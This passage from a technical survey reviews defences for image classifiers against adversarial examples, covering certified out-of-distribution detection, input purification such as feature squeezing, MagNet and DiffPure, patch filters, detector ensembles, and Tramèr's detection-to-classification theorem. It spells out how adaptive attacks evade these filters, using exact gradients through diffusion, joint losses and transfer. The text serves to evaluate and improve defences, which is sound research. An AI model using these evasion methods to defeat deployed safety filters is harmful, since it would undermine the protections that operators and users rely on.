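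Hein and colleagues, who had shown that a common type of network is provably overconfident far from its training data, proposed the natural fix. Their method, ACET, applies adversarial training to the outliers. At each step, an attack searches within ε of each outlier for the version that the network is most confident about, and training lowers the confidence there:

L_out(x) = max log Conf(x̂), over every x̂ within L∞ distance ε of x.

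ACET kept its confidence low on the attacked chimpanzee, but it comes with no guarantee, because the maximum in the formula is only as good as the attack that looks for it. Chen and colleagues and Azizmalayeri and colleagues developed the adversarial approach further. Azizmalayeri's group called its 2022 paper *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method Is Not Robust!*

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, notes that adversarial training also often reduces accuracy considerably, even with familiar images alone, and that adding outliers may further reduce accuracy on familiar images. The outliers have to represent what the system will encounter in use, which the defender may not know.

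### Certified bounds on confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues developed GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), which computes a provable upper limit on the confidence that any change within ε can produce, instead of searching for the change that raises confidence most. It then trains the network to make that limit small.

It uses interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a is 0.5, b is 0.3, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.01. The unit normally outputs 0.7. The highest a and lowest b give its largest possible output, 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73, and the lowest a and highest b give its smallest, 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67. The next layer starts from this range, and so on to the logits. The ranges always contain every possible output, but they may be much wider than necessary because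 the calculation assumes the attacker can push each unit to its extreme independently of the others.

The final step converts limits on the logits into a limit on confidence. If no class's logit can exceed another's by more than m anywhere within the budget, then with ten classes

Conf(x̂) ≤ 1 / (1 + 9e^(−m)).

With m = 1, the limit on confidence is 23%, close to the 10% of a network that gives all ten classes equal confidence, but with m = 5 it is 94%, too high to be useful. Training therefore has to make the network almost flat around outliers. For the chimpanzee image, Bitterwolf and colleagues' network guarantees a confidence below 22.7% for every class under any perturbation within 0.01.

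The L∞ radii used in training were 0.3 on MNIST, 0.03 on SVHN and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and the guarantee does not cover larger perturbations. The CIFAR-10 radius is about 2.6/255, less than a third of the 8/255 that attacks on that dataset commonly use.

Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy on familiar images, whereas certified robustness for ordinary classification does reduce accuracy. One likely reason is that the network's output has to be flat only around outliers, which have no correct labels. The guarantees also extended to kinds of outlier absent from training. For example, a digit classifier trained without letters still had guaranteed low confidence on them.

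On harder data, though, ordinary novelty detection got worse. Some of the 50 million outliers drawn from a web image collection looked much like CIFAR-10 classes, or even belonged to them, so forcing low confidence around every outlier also made the network unsure about many familiar images. The solution was to apply the worst-case limit only to the outliers where it is easiest to achieve, such as the easiest 80%, which leaves the rest without a guarantee.

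For a filter meant to stop misclassification, the more serious limit is that these guarantees cover only attacks that start from an unfamiliar image. They do not rule out that a slightly altered cat is confidently classified as a dog, and a detector that rejects low-confidence inputs would accept it. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) states that it does not consider manipulated versions of familiar images. Its method, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with a separate certified network that only distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. This preserves the classifier's accuracy but leaves it as easy to fool as before. A later section covers the separate problem of certified detection for altered familiar images.

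*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) certifies standard out-of-distribution scores that previously had no guarantees, and also reports certified accuracy on familiar images. The method adds random noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and uses randomised smoothing, which combines the outputs from many noisy copies. A small change to the input can shift the combined output only slightly, so smoothing yields a certificate without analysing the network's layers. However, it takes a lot of computation because each input needs many passes through the network.

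More recent work has mostly strengthened the empirical side. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* flattens the loss during adversarial training, so that small changes to the network's parameters affect it less, and compares mainstream scores with and without adversarial training. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) adds noise to each input several times and rewards scores that stay stable. It tests this defense with projected gradient descent aimed at the score itself, over a range of attack budgets. More noise raised its robust accuracy but lowered its clean accuracy. Because the score depends on random noise, a convincing attack on it must average gradients over many draws, as the attacks on ME-Net and the log-odds detector did.

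## Filters that clean the input instead of rejecting it

With a purifier T in front of a classifier f, the system outputs f(T(x)). The attacker only needs to find an x′ close to x for which f(T(x′)) is wrong, because there is no detector to evade.

The same transformation can also detect attacks. The defender runs the classifier on both x and T(x) and raises an alarm if the labels differ, since cleaning should hardly affect a natural image but should undo an attack. PERT and the log-odds detector work this way, with random noise as the transformation. To avoid the alarm, the attacker needs the classifier to give the same wrong label before and after cleaning.

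### Blurring the image

Li and Li, who designed the PCA cascade, also suggested the 3×3 average blur, though they called the idea "overly simplistic". Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it works against fast gradient sign examples. It also worked against their own attack when the attack did not account for the blur. At a mean L2 distortion of 2.05, 80% of the low-confidence examples were no longer misclassified. High-confidence examples could still be misclassified after blurring, but they needed three times the distortion.

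Blurring removes some patterns much more than others. Suppose an attack raises and lowers alternate pixels by 0.1, like the squares of a chessboard. Every 3×3 block has five changes of one sign and four of the other, so a blur that averages each block reduces the change to 0.1/9, or about 0.01. If the attack instead raises a whole region by 0.1, the blur leaves the change intact except at the region's edges.

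An attacker who knows about the blur can use gradient descent to find patterns that survive it. The blur computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, as a convolutional layer does, with nine fixed weights of 1/9. Carlini and Wagner therefore treated F(blur(x)) as an ordinary network with one more layer and ran their usual attack on it. The mean distortion of the adversarial examples did not increase.

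### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, builds a detector from two simple transformations. The first reduces colour depth to b bits by rounding each pixel value to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels. With one bit, a black pixel that an attacker has raised from 0 to 0.4 becomes black again. The second, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated changes. Rounding should therefore catch small changes to many pixels, while smoothing should catch large changes to a few.

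The detector runs the classifier on the original image, the rounded one and the smoothed one. Its score is the largest L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between any two of the three probability vectors. If the classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.2, 0.8) for the smoothed copy, the distance between them is 1.4, above the threshold of 0.3076 that worked best on MNIST. The detector was 99.74% accurate on an even mix of clean images and examples from fast gradient sign and JSMA. A simplified version without the rounding was 98.8% accurate on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against several Carlini–Wagner attacks. All of these attacks were oblivious, meaning they were not designed to evade the detector.

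He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked each transformation separately and then the whole detector. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image, so the filters differ only in the mean L2 distortion the attacks needed.

| Filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour depth (1 bit for MNIST, 3 for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing (3×3 for MNIST, 2×2 for CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
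| Full detector (same colour depths, 2×2 smoothing) | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing alone gave no protection, and a larger 5×5 filter on MNIST made the attack easier, with a distortion of only 0.612. Rounding has no useful gradient, so He and colleagues ran the ordinary attack from many random starts, checked after each step whether the rounded image was misclassified, and kept the successful image with the least distortion. To attack the full detector, they followed the combined gradients of the original and smoothed branches and used the rounded branch only to compute the final score.

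The CIFAR-10 figure for colour-depth reduction (0.945) overstates the protection from rounding, because the attack on rounding alone searched poorly. An image that passes the full detector gets similar outputs on all three versions, so it usually fools the classifier after rounding too. Yet the attack on the full detector needed less distortion than the attack on rounding alone. The images that evaded the full detector also had a lower average score (0.168) than the untouched originals (0.225).

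On MNIST, the detector multiplied the distortion an attack needed by about three and a half. He and colleagues describe a distortion of 4.76 as still very small, but Carlini and Wagner thought people begin to notice changes at 3.81. MNIST suits this filter unusually well, because its digits are nearly black and white and a change to a black pixel has no effect until it reaches 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the changes remained too small to see.

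### MagNet's autoencoders

MagNet, which Meng and Chen also proposed in 2017, learns its transformation from data by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Trained only on clean images, the autoencoder should reconstruct natural images well and move slightly unusual ones closer to the training data.

MagNet uses this reconstruction to detect adversarial inputs and to purify them. It rejects an input that differs too much from its reconstruction, or whose class probabilities change too much after reconstruction. It then passes the remaining inputs through an autoencoder and classifies the result. Detection is meant to catch large adversarial changes, and purification is meant to remove those too small to detect. MagNet can also choose its autoencoders at random from a collection, so that the attacker doesn't know which ones are in use.

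Autoencoders are differentiable, so a white-box attacker can include them in the attack like any other layers. Meng and Chen claimed only that MagNet protects against attackers who don't know its parameters. In a separate paper that year, Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders and crafted adversarial images against them, relying on those images to transfer to MagNet's. The images evaded MagNet with only slightly more distortion than an undefended classifier requires. Choosing among autoencoders at random offers little protection if one adversarial image works against most of them.

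### Adding noise and removing it again

Generative models became much better over the next five years. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which relies on a diffusion model's ability to turn noise into realistic images a little at a time. It works as follows:

1. Take the input x_a, which may be adversarial, and mix it with random noise: x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · z, where z is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen diffusion time t* grows.
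2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. At each step it removes some of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh randomness.
3. Give the resulting image to the ordinary classifier.

The method needs no adversarial examples for training and no change to the classifier. The choice of t* is a compromise, because too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the image's content.

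Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the noise increases, but the two can remain distinguishable. Suppose α is 0.9 and the attack shifts every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about ten times the shift in any one value. But because the noise is independent from value to value and the attack is coordinated, the total shift along the direction of the attack is about 1.65 after scaling, five times the standard deviation of the noise. Purification therefore works only if the denoising steps and the classifier do not respond to the remaining signal.

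A second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound equals the size of the attack plus terms that grow with t*, so it is smallest with no purification. This is a reason not to add too much noise, but it does not prove that purification removes any of the attack.

DiffPure had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues claimed it outperformed adversarial training by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet.

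### What accurate gradients did to the results

To attack DiffPure directly, an attacker must compute how each input pixel affects the result after dozens of denoising steps. Ordinary software stores every intermediate calculation, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. For years, evaluators used approximations that needed less memory.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that gradient substitution (BPDA) with the identity function works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, but diffusion makes larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the identity function no longer matches the real process. A learned substitute can fail too. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that used a separate network to approximate a diffusion purifier did no better than random noise. Another attack used more compute, running for two days on two A100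 processors, and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. That figure may exaggerate the attack's strength, because the test started with only 64 correctly classified images and random purification sometimes causes errors without any attack.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the diffusion process. It needs little memory, but numerical error makes the gradient inexact. Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient but takes extra computation. The attacker saves only the image and the random noise at each step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and multiplying its derivative into the running total.

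The table shows published results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last row comes from *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026).

| Evaluation | Gradient | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint approximation | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack* (2023) | Computed in segments, with a surrogate loss | 87.50% | 46.88% |
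| *ADBM* (2024) | Exact, averaged over many runs | 90.49% | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact, averaged over 20 runs | 93.33% | 42.75% |

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another estimate of 46.84%, also from exact gradients with averaging. The evaluations use different implementations, so gaps of a few points between the later rows mean little. In all of them, robust accuracy is more than 20 points below the original claim. Du and colleagues measured 35.29% for a purifier built on a different diffusion model. An older type of purifier, which cleans images with an energy-based model, had a robust accuracy of 6.08%.

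Random purification makes a defence harder to evaluate as well as harder to attack. If an evaluator tries an image repeatedly and stops at the first wrong answer, chance failures count as successful attacks. Du and colleagues instead saved the final adversarial images, purified each one 50 times and classified it by the average output. Compared with a single run, this lowered robust accuracy against their own attack from 45.69% to 42.75%, but raised it against the DiffAttack images from 55.49% to 61.57%. Averaging tends to produce the label that is more common across the runs. That label was still correct for many of the DiffAttack images, so the published robust accuracy of 46.88% had overstated that attack's strength.

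*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who also knows the purifier's random choices. It concluded that the defences' remaining robustness comes from randomness, which helps them avoid effective attacks, and that they can't remove the perturbation itself. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly suggests that purifiers rarely restore the classifier's original response, and more often suppress the perturbation's effect or redirect it. The randomness does offer protection, because a real attacker can't predict fresh random numbers, but as with dropout uncertainty, the attacker can still succeed by finding an image that works for most random draws.

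Some recent evaluations still rely on weaker attacks or approximate gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion purifiers and that projected gradient descent with averaging is more effective, but it uses AutoAttack with full gradients so that its results are comparable with adversarial training. *NADD* (2026) uses adjoint gradients where it cannot compute exact ones.

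### Purification or adversarial training

DiffPure's 42.75% is a substantial improvement over an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, which gets almost nothing right under projected gradient descent, but it is much lower than adversarial training achieves. In the original comparison, DiffPure scored 70.64%, at most 5.44 points above the best adversarially trained network, which therefore scored at least 65%. Better attacks should lower that network's score much less, because it contains no long random process that makes gradients unreliable, so DiffPure's claimed advantage has become a deficit of about 20 points.

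Purification can still suit an engineer who cannot retrain the classifier, and it preserves clean accuracy well. However, it takes a lot of computation. The 93.33% in the table requires 50 purifications per image, and one purification gives 89%. Fewer denoising steps would reduce the computation, but in *ADBM*, cutting DiffPure from 100 steps to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 90.49% to 68.75% and robust accuracy from 45.83% to 31.25%. Adding less noise doesn't help either. *DiffAttack* found that purifiers with a short diffusion process are vulnerable, partly because their gradients are easier to compute.

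The other supposed advantage is that a purifier, unlike adversarial training, isn't limited to one kind of attack. Nie and colleagues reported gains of up to 36 points against attacks that the competing networks had not trained on. But in 2025 Kassis and colleagues introduced DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, limited by a measure of perceived similarity instead of L2 or L∞. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. That figure can't be compared directly with the 42.75%, because the attacker's limit is different. The result still repeats the lesson of the 3×3 blur, since denoisers struggle to remove changes that resemble the broad patterns of natural images. *TARO* proposes a purifier that kept substantially more accuracy under this attack, but the evidence comes from the purifier's designers.

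### Finding and covering a patch

Some attackers change only a small region of the image, called an adversarial patch, but change it as much as they like. The main constraint is the size of the patch, and L2 and L∞ limits don't apply. Attackers can print the patch on a sticker or a shirt, so they don't need access to the digital image. A conspicuous, confined change should be easier to filter, because the defender can cover the patch and run the network on the rest of the image.

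Filters locate patches in different ways. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) smooths areas where pixel values vary sharply. Jedi finds areas of high entropy, where pixels are unusually unpredictable. Themis finds dense clusters of strong activations in the network's first layer and raises an alarm if covering one changes the output. Like feature squeezing, it detects attacks by a change in prediction, so it can miss attacks that fail to change the output.

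*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) argues that relying on one activation threshold makes such filters brittle, because an attacker can adapt to it. SpaNN adds up the first layer's activations at each position. For each of 20 values of β from 0 to 0.95, it marks the positions where the sum exceeds a fraction β of the maximum and groups neighbouring marked positions into clusters. It then records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, and the mean and spread of the distances within clusters. A small network classifies the image from the resulting 80 numbers.

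On ImageNet photographs with one patch that fooled the classifier, SpaNN was 96.7% accurate and Themis 97.7%. When the patch failed to fool the classifier, SpaNN was still 96.4% accurate, but Themis fell to 59.2%. SpaNN can therefore warn of attempts before one succeeds. It only detects patches, and its designers leave removing them to future work.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on SpaNN, minimising (1 − γ) times the usual attack loss plus γ times SpaNN's score, for seven values of γ. As γ increased, the patches lost their effect on the network faster than they escaped detection, and the researchers concluded that SpaNN is robust. However, they reported the two rates separately, so we don't know how often a patch both fooled the network and escaped detection. SpaNN's thresholding and clustering steps also have no useful gradient, so the attack may have failed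 because it lacked a good approximation of one. The same patches reduced detection rates for Jedi and Themis far below those their designers had reported under adaptive attack, although the patches weren't optimised against either defence.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences on networks that locate people in pictures, using 94 kinds of patch, mostly to hide a person from the network. The main measure was average precision (AP), which summarises how reliably a network finds people without false detections. With no defence, AP under attack averaged 30.7% across 11 networks. The best filter, NutNet, raised it to 76.5%, followed by PAD at 76.1% and NAPGuard at 75.9%. NAPGuard located patches most accurately but restored slightly less AP than the other two.

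Patches designed to look natural were harder to filter. They were weaker attacks, with AP above 71% before any defence, but most filters barely raised it and one lowered it. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between these patches and ordinary ones, and attribute the problem to how the patches' distribution differs from that of the filters' training data. Training three filters on a wider range of patches helped even with unfamiliar ones. One of them, SAC, improved from 4.2% to 71.3% on a patch design absent from the new training data.

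Adaptive attacks then separated the defences:

- SAC, which trains a network to outline patches, was easy to bypass.
- LGS failed once the attacker added a term for smoothness to the patch's loss, which removed the sharp variation it looks for.
- NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model to find and repair patches.
- PAD, which relies on a large image-segmentation model, was largely unaffected.
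- Jedi and Z-Mask, which looks for excessive activations, held up relatively well.

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the difficulty of optimising through its complex model, and DIFFender's to its randomness. Early evaluations of DiffPure faced the same obstacles, and better gradients later overcame much of its apparent robustness. The explanation for Jedi and Z-Mask is stronger: a patch may need high entropy or excessive activations to work, so suppressing them weakens the attack. But the SpaNN experiment counts against Jedi, and both filters were among the weaker ones against non-adaptive attacks, with average APs of 58.9% and 56.7%. PAD takes about 32 seconds per image and, in tests with printed patches, often mistook people for patches.

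A certified defence avoids this uncertainty within stated limits on the number and size of patches. ObjectSeeker divides the image along many lines, covers each side in turn, and combines the objects it finds in the uncovered parts. Against an ordinary single-patch attack on one network, it reached an AP of 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet. Its guarantee also covers attackers who know the defence, but the computation required for the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of patches.

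## Whether a detector makes robustness easier or only moves the problem

A detector computes its score from the same input as the classifier, so an attacker who can change the input can influence both. If the classifier mislabels some inputs within the perturbation budget around an image, the detector secures that image only if it rejects all of them.

Detecting adversarial inputs might still be easier than classifying them correctly. A detector only has to accept or reject each input, and it can safely reject altered images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Most of the detectors in earlier sections failed anyway, which suggests that they moved the problem without making it easier. But these failures don't rule out a better detector, or a combination in which each detector catches attacks that the others miss.

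### Combining detectors

In 2017, Warren He and colleagues tested three combinations, including feature squeezing and the "specialists+1" ensemble, which Mahdieh Abbasi and Gagné had proposed for MNIST. For each digit, Abbasi and Gagné listed the classes that fast gradient sign attacks most often turn it into. They trained one specialist network on only the listed classes and a second on only the remaining ones. The ensemble has 21 networks: two specialists for each of the ten digits and a generalist trained on all the classes.

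Each class belongs to exactly one specialist in every pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If all eleven agree, the system averages their outputs and its confidence is high. If no class gets all eleven votes, the system averages all 21 outputs, which lowers the confidence, and the defender rejects the image.

An attacker who wants the label "7" must make eleven networks output it at once. He et al. summed the networks' attack losses and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the sum. It succeeded on every image, with higher confidence than the average clean image gets. The mean L2 distortion was 3.87, only 6% more than the 3.65 needed to fool a single network with similar confidence. When the target was one of the classes listed as likely confusions for the image's true digit, the mean was 3.06. The ensemble was weakest against the confusions it was designed around, probably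 because those labels are the easiest to reach in any network.

The third combination joined detectors that nobody had designed to work together: Gong's binary network, Metzen's network on inner layers, and Feinman and colleagues' density score. The system rejects an image if any of the three does. To attack it, He and colleagues took the highest of the three detector outputs,

D(x) = max( D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x) ),

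and used it as the detector's logit in the combined function G described earlier. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18, or by about 60%. Metzen's detector alone had raised it by 34% in Carlini and Wagner's tests, on a network with a different baseline, so the other two detectors may have added something. The changes were still too small to see. The combination also rejects more clean images, up to 15% if each detector rejects 5%.

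He and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples transfer between detectors, so they made images to evade one detector and tested them on the others.

| Images made to evade | Evaded Gong's detector | Evaded Metzen's detector | Evaded density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density score | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density score added almost nothing, because nearly every image that evaded either trained detector also evaded the density score. Attacks transferred between the two trained detectors only about 50% of the time, so transfer cannot fully explain why the combination was weak. The attack on the combination did not depend on transfer, because it optimised against all three detectors together. Gursoy and Mansard also hoped that no attack could make three different signals look normal at once, but their detector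 failed against a joint attack too.

### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

Tramèr proved a more general result in 2022. If a classifier with a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 80% at distance ε, then there is a classifier without a reject option that has a robust accuracy of at least 80% at distance ε/2. This second classifier is also at least as accurate on clean inputs as the original system.

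The new classifier uses the old system as a component. Given a possibly altered input x̂, it works as follows:

1. Run the old system on x̂. If the system accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

The proof starts with a clean input x, with true label y, on which the old system is robust. By definition, the system accepts x and labels it y, and it gives the same label to any other input it accepts within ε of x. The attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away.

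If the system accepts x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted input, because the system accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different accepted input x′ first, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x, so its label is also y.

The new classifier is therefore correct for every x̂ within ε/2 of x whenever the old system was robust on x at ε, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the old system's at ε. On clean inputs, it gives the same label as the old system whenever that system gives one, and it may also classify some of the rejected inputs correctly.

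For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, with a clean input of class A at 0, a clean input of class B at 3, and ε = 2. The system labels inputs from −0.2 to 0.2 as A and inputs from 2.1 to 3.9 as B, and rejects everything else. It is robust on both clean inputs because it labels nothing within 2 of 0 as B and nothing within 2 of 3 as A.

If an attacker moves the first input from 0 to 1, a distance of ε/2, the old system rejects it, so the new classifier searches from 0 to 2. The only accepted inputs there lie between 0 and 0.2, so it answers A. If the attacker moves the input to 1.3 instead, the search covers 0.3 to 2.3, finds only inputs labelled B, and gives the wrong answer. The old system handled 1.3 correctly by rejecting it. Because the new classifier always has to answer, it is robust over only half the distance that the old system was.

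Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message to protect it from noise. In a simple code, the sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the result is neither 000 nor 111, so the receiver detects the error. If only one bit flips, the receiver can also correct it, because 010, for example, is closer to 000 than to 111. This code detects two errors but corrects only one, and in general a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many. In the comparison, clean inputs correspond to valid messages, adversarial changes to noise, and the search for a nearby accepted input to decoding.

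### The reverse construction and its cost

A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can also be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on its input, then searches every point within ε/2 of that input and rejects the input if any of them gets a different label.

Suppose the classifier is robust at ε/2 around x, and an attacker moves x to x̂, up to ε away. The midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint correctly. If the detector accepts x̂, then every point within ε/2 of x̂ has the same label as x̂, including the midpoint. The label of x̂ must therefore be correct. (This step works for L2 and L∞, but not always for L0. If two images differ in three pixels, every other image differs from at least one of them in two or more.)

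This direction lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects clean inputs close to a decision boundary. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of clean images correctly but is robust at ε/2 on only 65%. The detector then correctly labels 65% of clean images and rejects most or all of the other 25% that the classifier had got right, a loss the defender would notice even without an attack.

A practical system can replace the exhaustive search with projected gradient descent, and reject an input if the search finds a nearby input with a different label. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy without rejection was 44.8% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The attack on the system searched for images that the network mislabels and that lie far from its decision boundary. The paper's main results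 give a robust accuracy with detection of 63.4% under this attack, but a second table gives 45.8% for an adversarially trained model with rejection under the same attack objective. The gain from rejection may therefore be about 19 percentage points or only one. AutoAttack, which ignores the rejection rule, gave 59.2% on the model in the second table.

Both theorems also depend on a lenient measure, because robust accuracy with detection doesn't penalise the system for rejecting an altered input, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports that a detector called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at an L∞ budget of 0.4. But for 99.3% of test images, a change of at most 0.02 could make CCAT reject the image. An attacker could use such a change to stop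 a self-driving car from recognising a road sign.

Chen and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. For changes up to a fraction α of the budget, the system must give the right label, and only beyond that may it reject. For two classes, they prove that rejecting inputs near the decision boundary meets this standard if the underlying classifier is robust at a large enough distance. With the best choice of how near is too near, that distance is

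(1 + α) · ε / 2.

With α = 0, this equals the ε/2 in Tramèr's theorem. If the system may not reject changes smaller than a quarter of the budget, the classifier has to be robust at 62.5% of the budget. With α = 1, it has to be robust at the full budget, so the reject option doesn't help. Chen and colleagues also show that the bound is tight for some simple data distributions. Under this guarantee, detection therefore improves on classification by at most a factor of two in distance, and the advantage shrinks as α increases.

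### Checking a published claim

Tramèr's first theorem is most useful as a plausibility check. It converts a claim about a detector into a claim about a classifier, and engineers know roughly which classifier claims are believable because robust classification has a long record of failed and successful defences.

Few papers on detectors report robust accuracy with detection, but many report the error rates needed to bound it. A system fails on an input if it mislabels the clean version, rejects the clean version, or accepts an adversarial version that fools the classifier. So

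robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − FPR − FNR − clean error,

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of adversarial examples that the detector accepts. Both must come from the same threshold, so an AUROC is not enough. The formula can count one image twice, for example if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it. The paper's implied claim may therefore be even stronger than the result.

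Raghuram and colleagues (2021), for example, reported a CIFAR-10 detector that accepts at most 19% of adaptive attacks at an L2 budget of 4.0, while rejecting at most 20% of clean images. Subtracting those two rates and the classifier's 5% error from 100% leaves 56%. By the theorem, their detector yields a slow classifier with at least that robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%. Their MNIST claim is even harder to believe. Its budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class, so an attacker can often replace a digit with a different one.

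Miller and colleagues (2019) claimed results that imply a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9. At half that budget, 1.45, the best classifier had a robust accuracy of 30%. Either their detector had led to an unreported breakthrough in robust classification, or a better attack would defeat it.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the state of the art. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results.

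| Detector | Budget ε | Implied robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout (Feinman) | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Per-class detectors (Yin) | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Miller | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee) | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Generative classifier | L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Log-odds (Roth) | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

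These figures are high mainly because most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of worst-case robustness. Some designers never claimed worst-case robustness, so the check shows how far their measurements are from it and does not prove their claims false. But the check also flagged detectors that had passed adaptive tests. *GAT* (2019), which introduced Yin, Kolouri and Rohde's per-class detectors, presents them as able to withstand adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated the generative classifier with feature matching and greatly reduced the robustness of the per-class detectors under an L∞ budget.

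The check can identify implausibly strong claims, but passing it is no evidence of robustness. The log-odds detector is one of the two that passed, with 66% against 79%, yet the logit-matching attack described earlier defeated it completely.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the check to their own full system, which also retrains on each batch of incoming, possibly altered images before labelling them. Its robust accuracy with detection was 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which they note is below the 79% that classifiers reached at half the budget. The comparison is only a rough guide, though, because the theorem assumes a system that stays fixed while the classifier searches, and theirs retrains on its inputs.

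### Comparison with newer classifiers

The best classifiers have improved since 2022, so some of Tramèr's comparisons may be out of date. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists entries from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, as of March 2026. These entries reach 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) range from 27% to 64% at the same budget.

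Robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, so none of these classifiers can exceed 66.10% at 10/255 or 13/255, where Lee and colleagues' detector implies 81% and the generative classifier implies 80%. Both claims still look implausible. The 96% that Ma and Liu's (2019) CIFAR-10 detector implies at 2/255 also looks implausible, because the robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* compares under L∞ attacks label at most 94% of images correctly even without an attack.

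ImageNet classifiers have improved more. Tramèr compared Ma and Liu's ImageNet result, which implies 68% robust accuracy at 1/255, with the 55% reached by the best classifier. *VanillaBench* includes ImageNet classifiers that reach up to 64% at 4/255. Their robust accuracy at 1/255 must be at least as high, so 68% may no longer be surprising. For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* uses a budget of 0.5, so it does not update the figure of 30% at 1.45, and the comparison with Miller and colleagues' claim still relies on the 2022 result.

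An evaluator should also compare a detector with classifiers trained on the same data, because turning a detector into a classifier requires no new training examples. Tramèr's CIFAR-10 figures come from a classifier trained without outside images, while some leaderboard entries use extra data.

### What the theorem does not cover

The new classifier is too slow to run. Its second step must check every input within ε/2, and even two settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would give 2³⁰⁷² candidates. Gradient descent could search faster, but it might miss the accepted input, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

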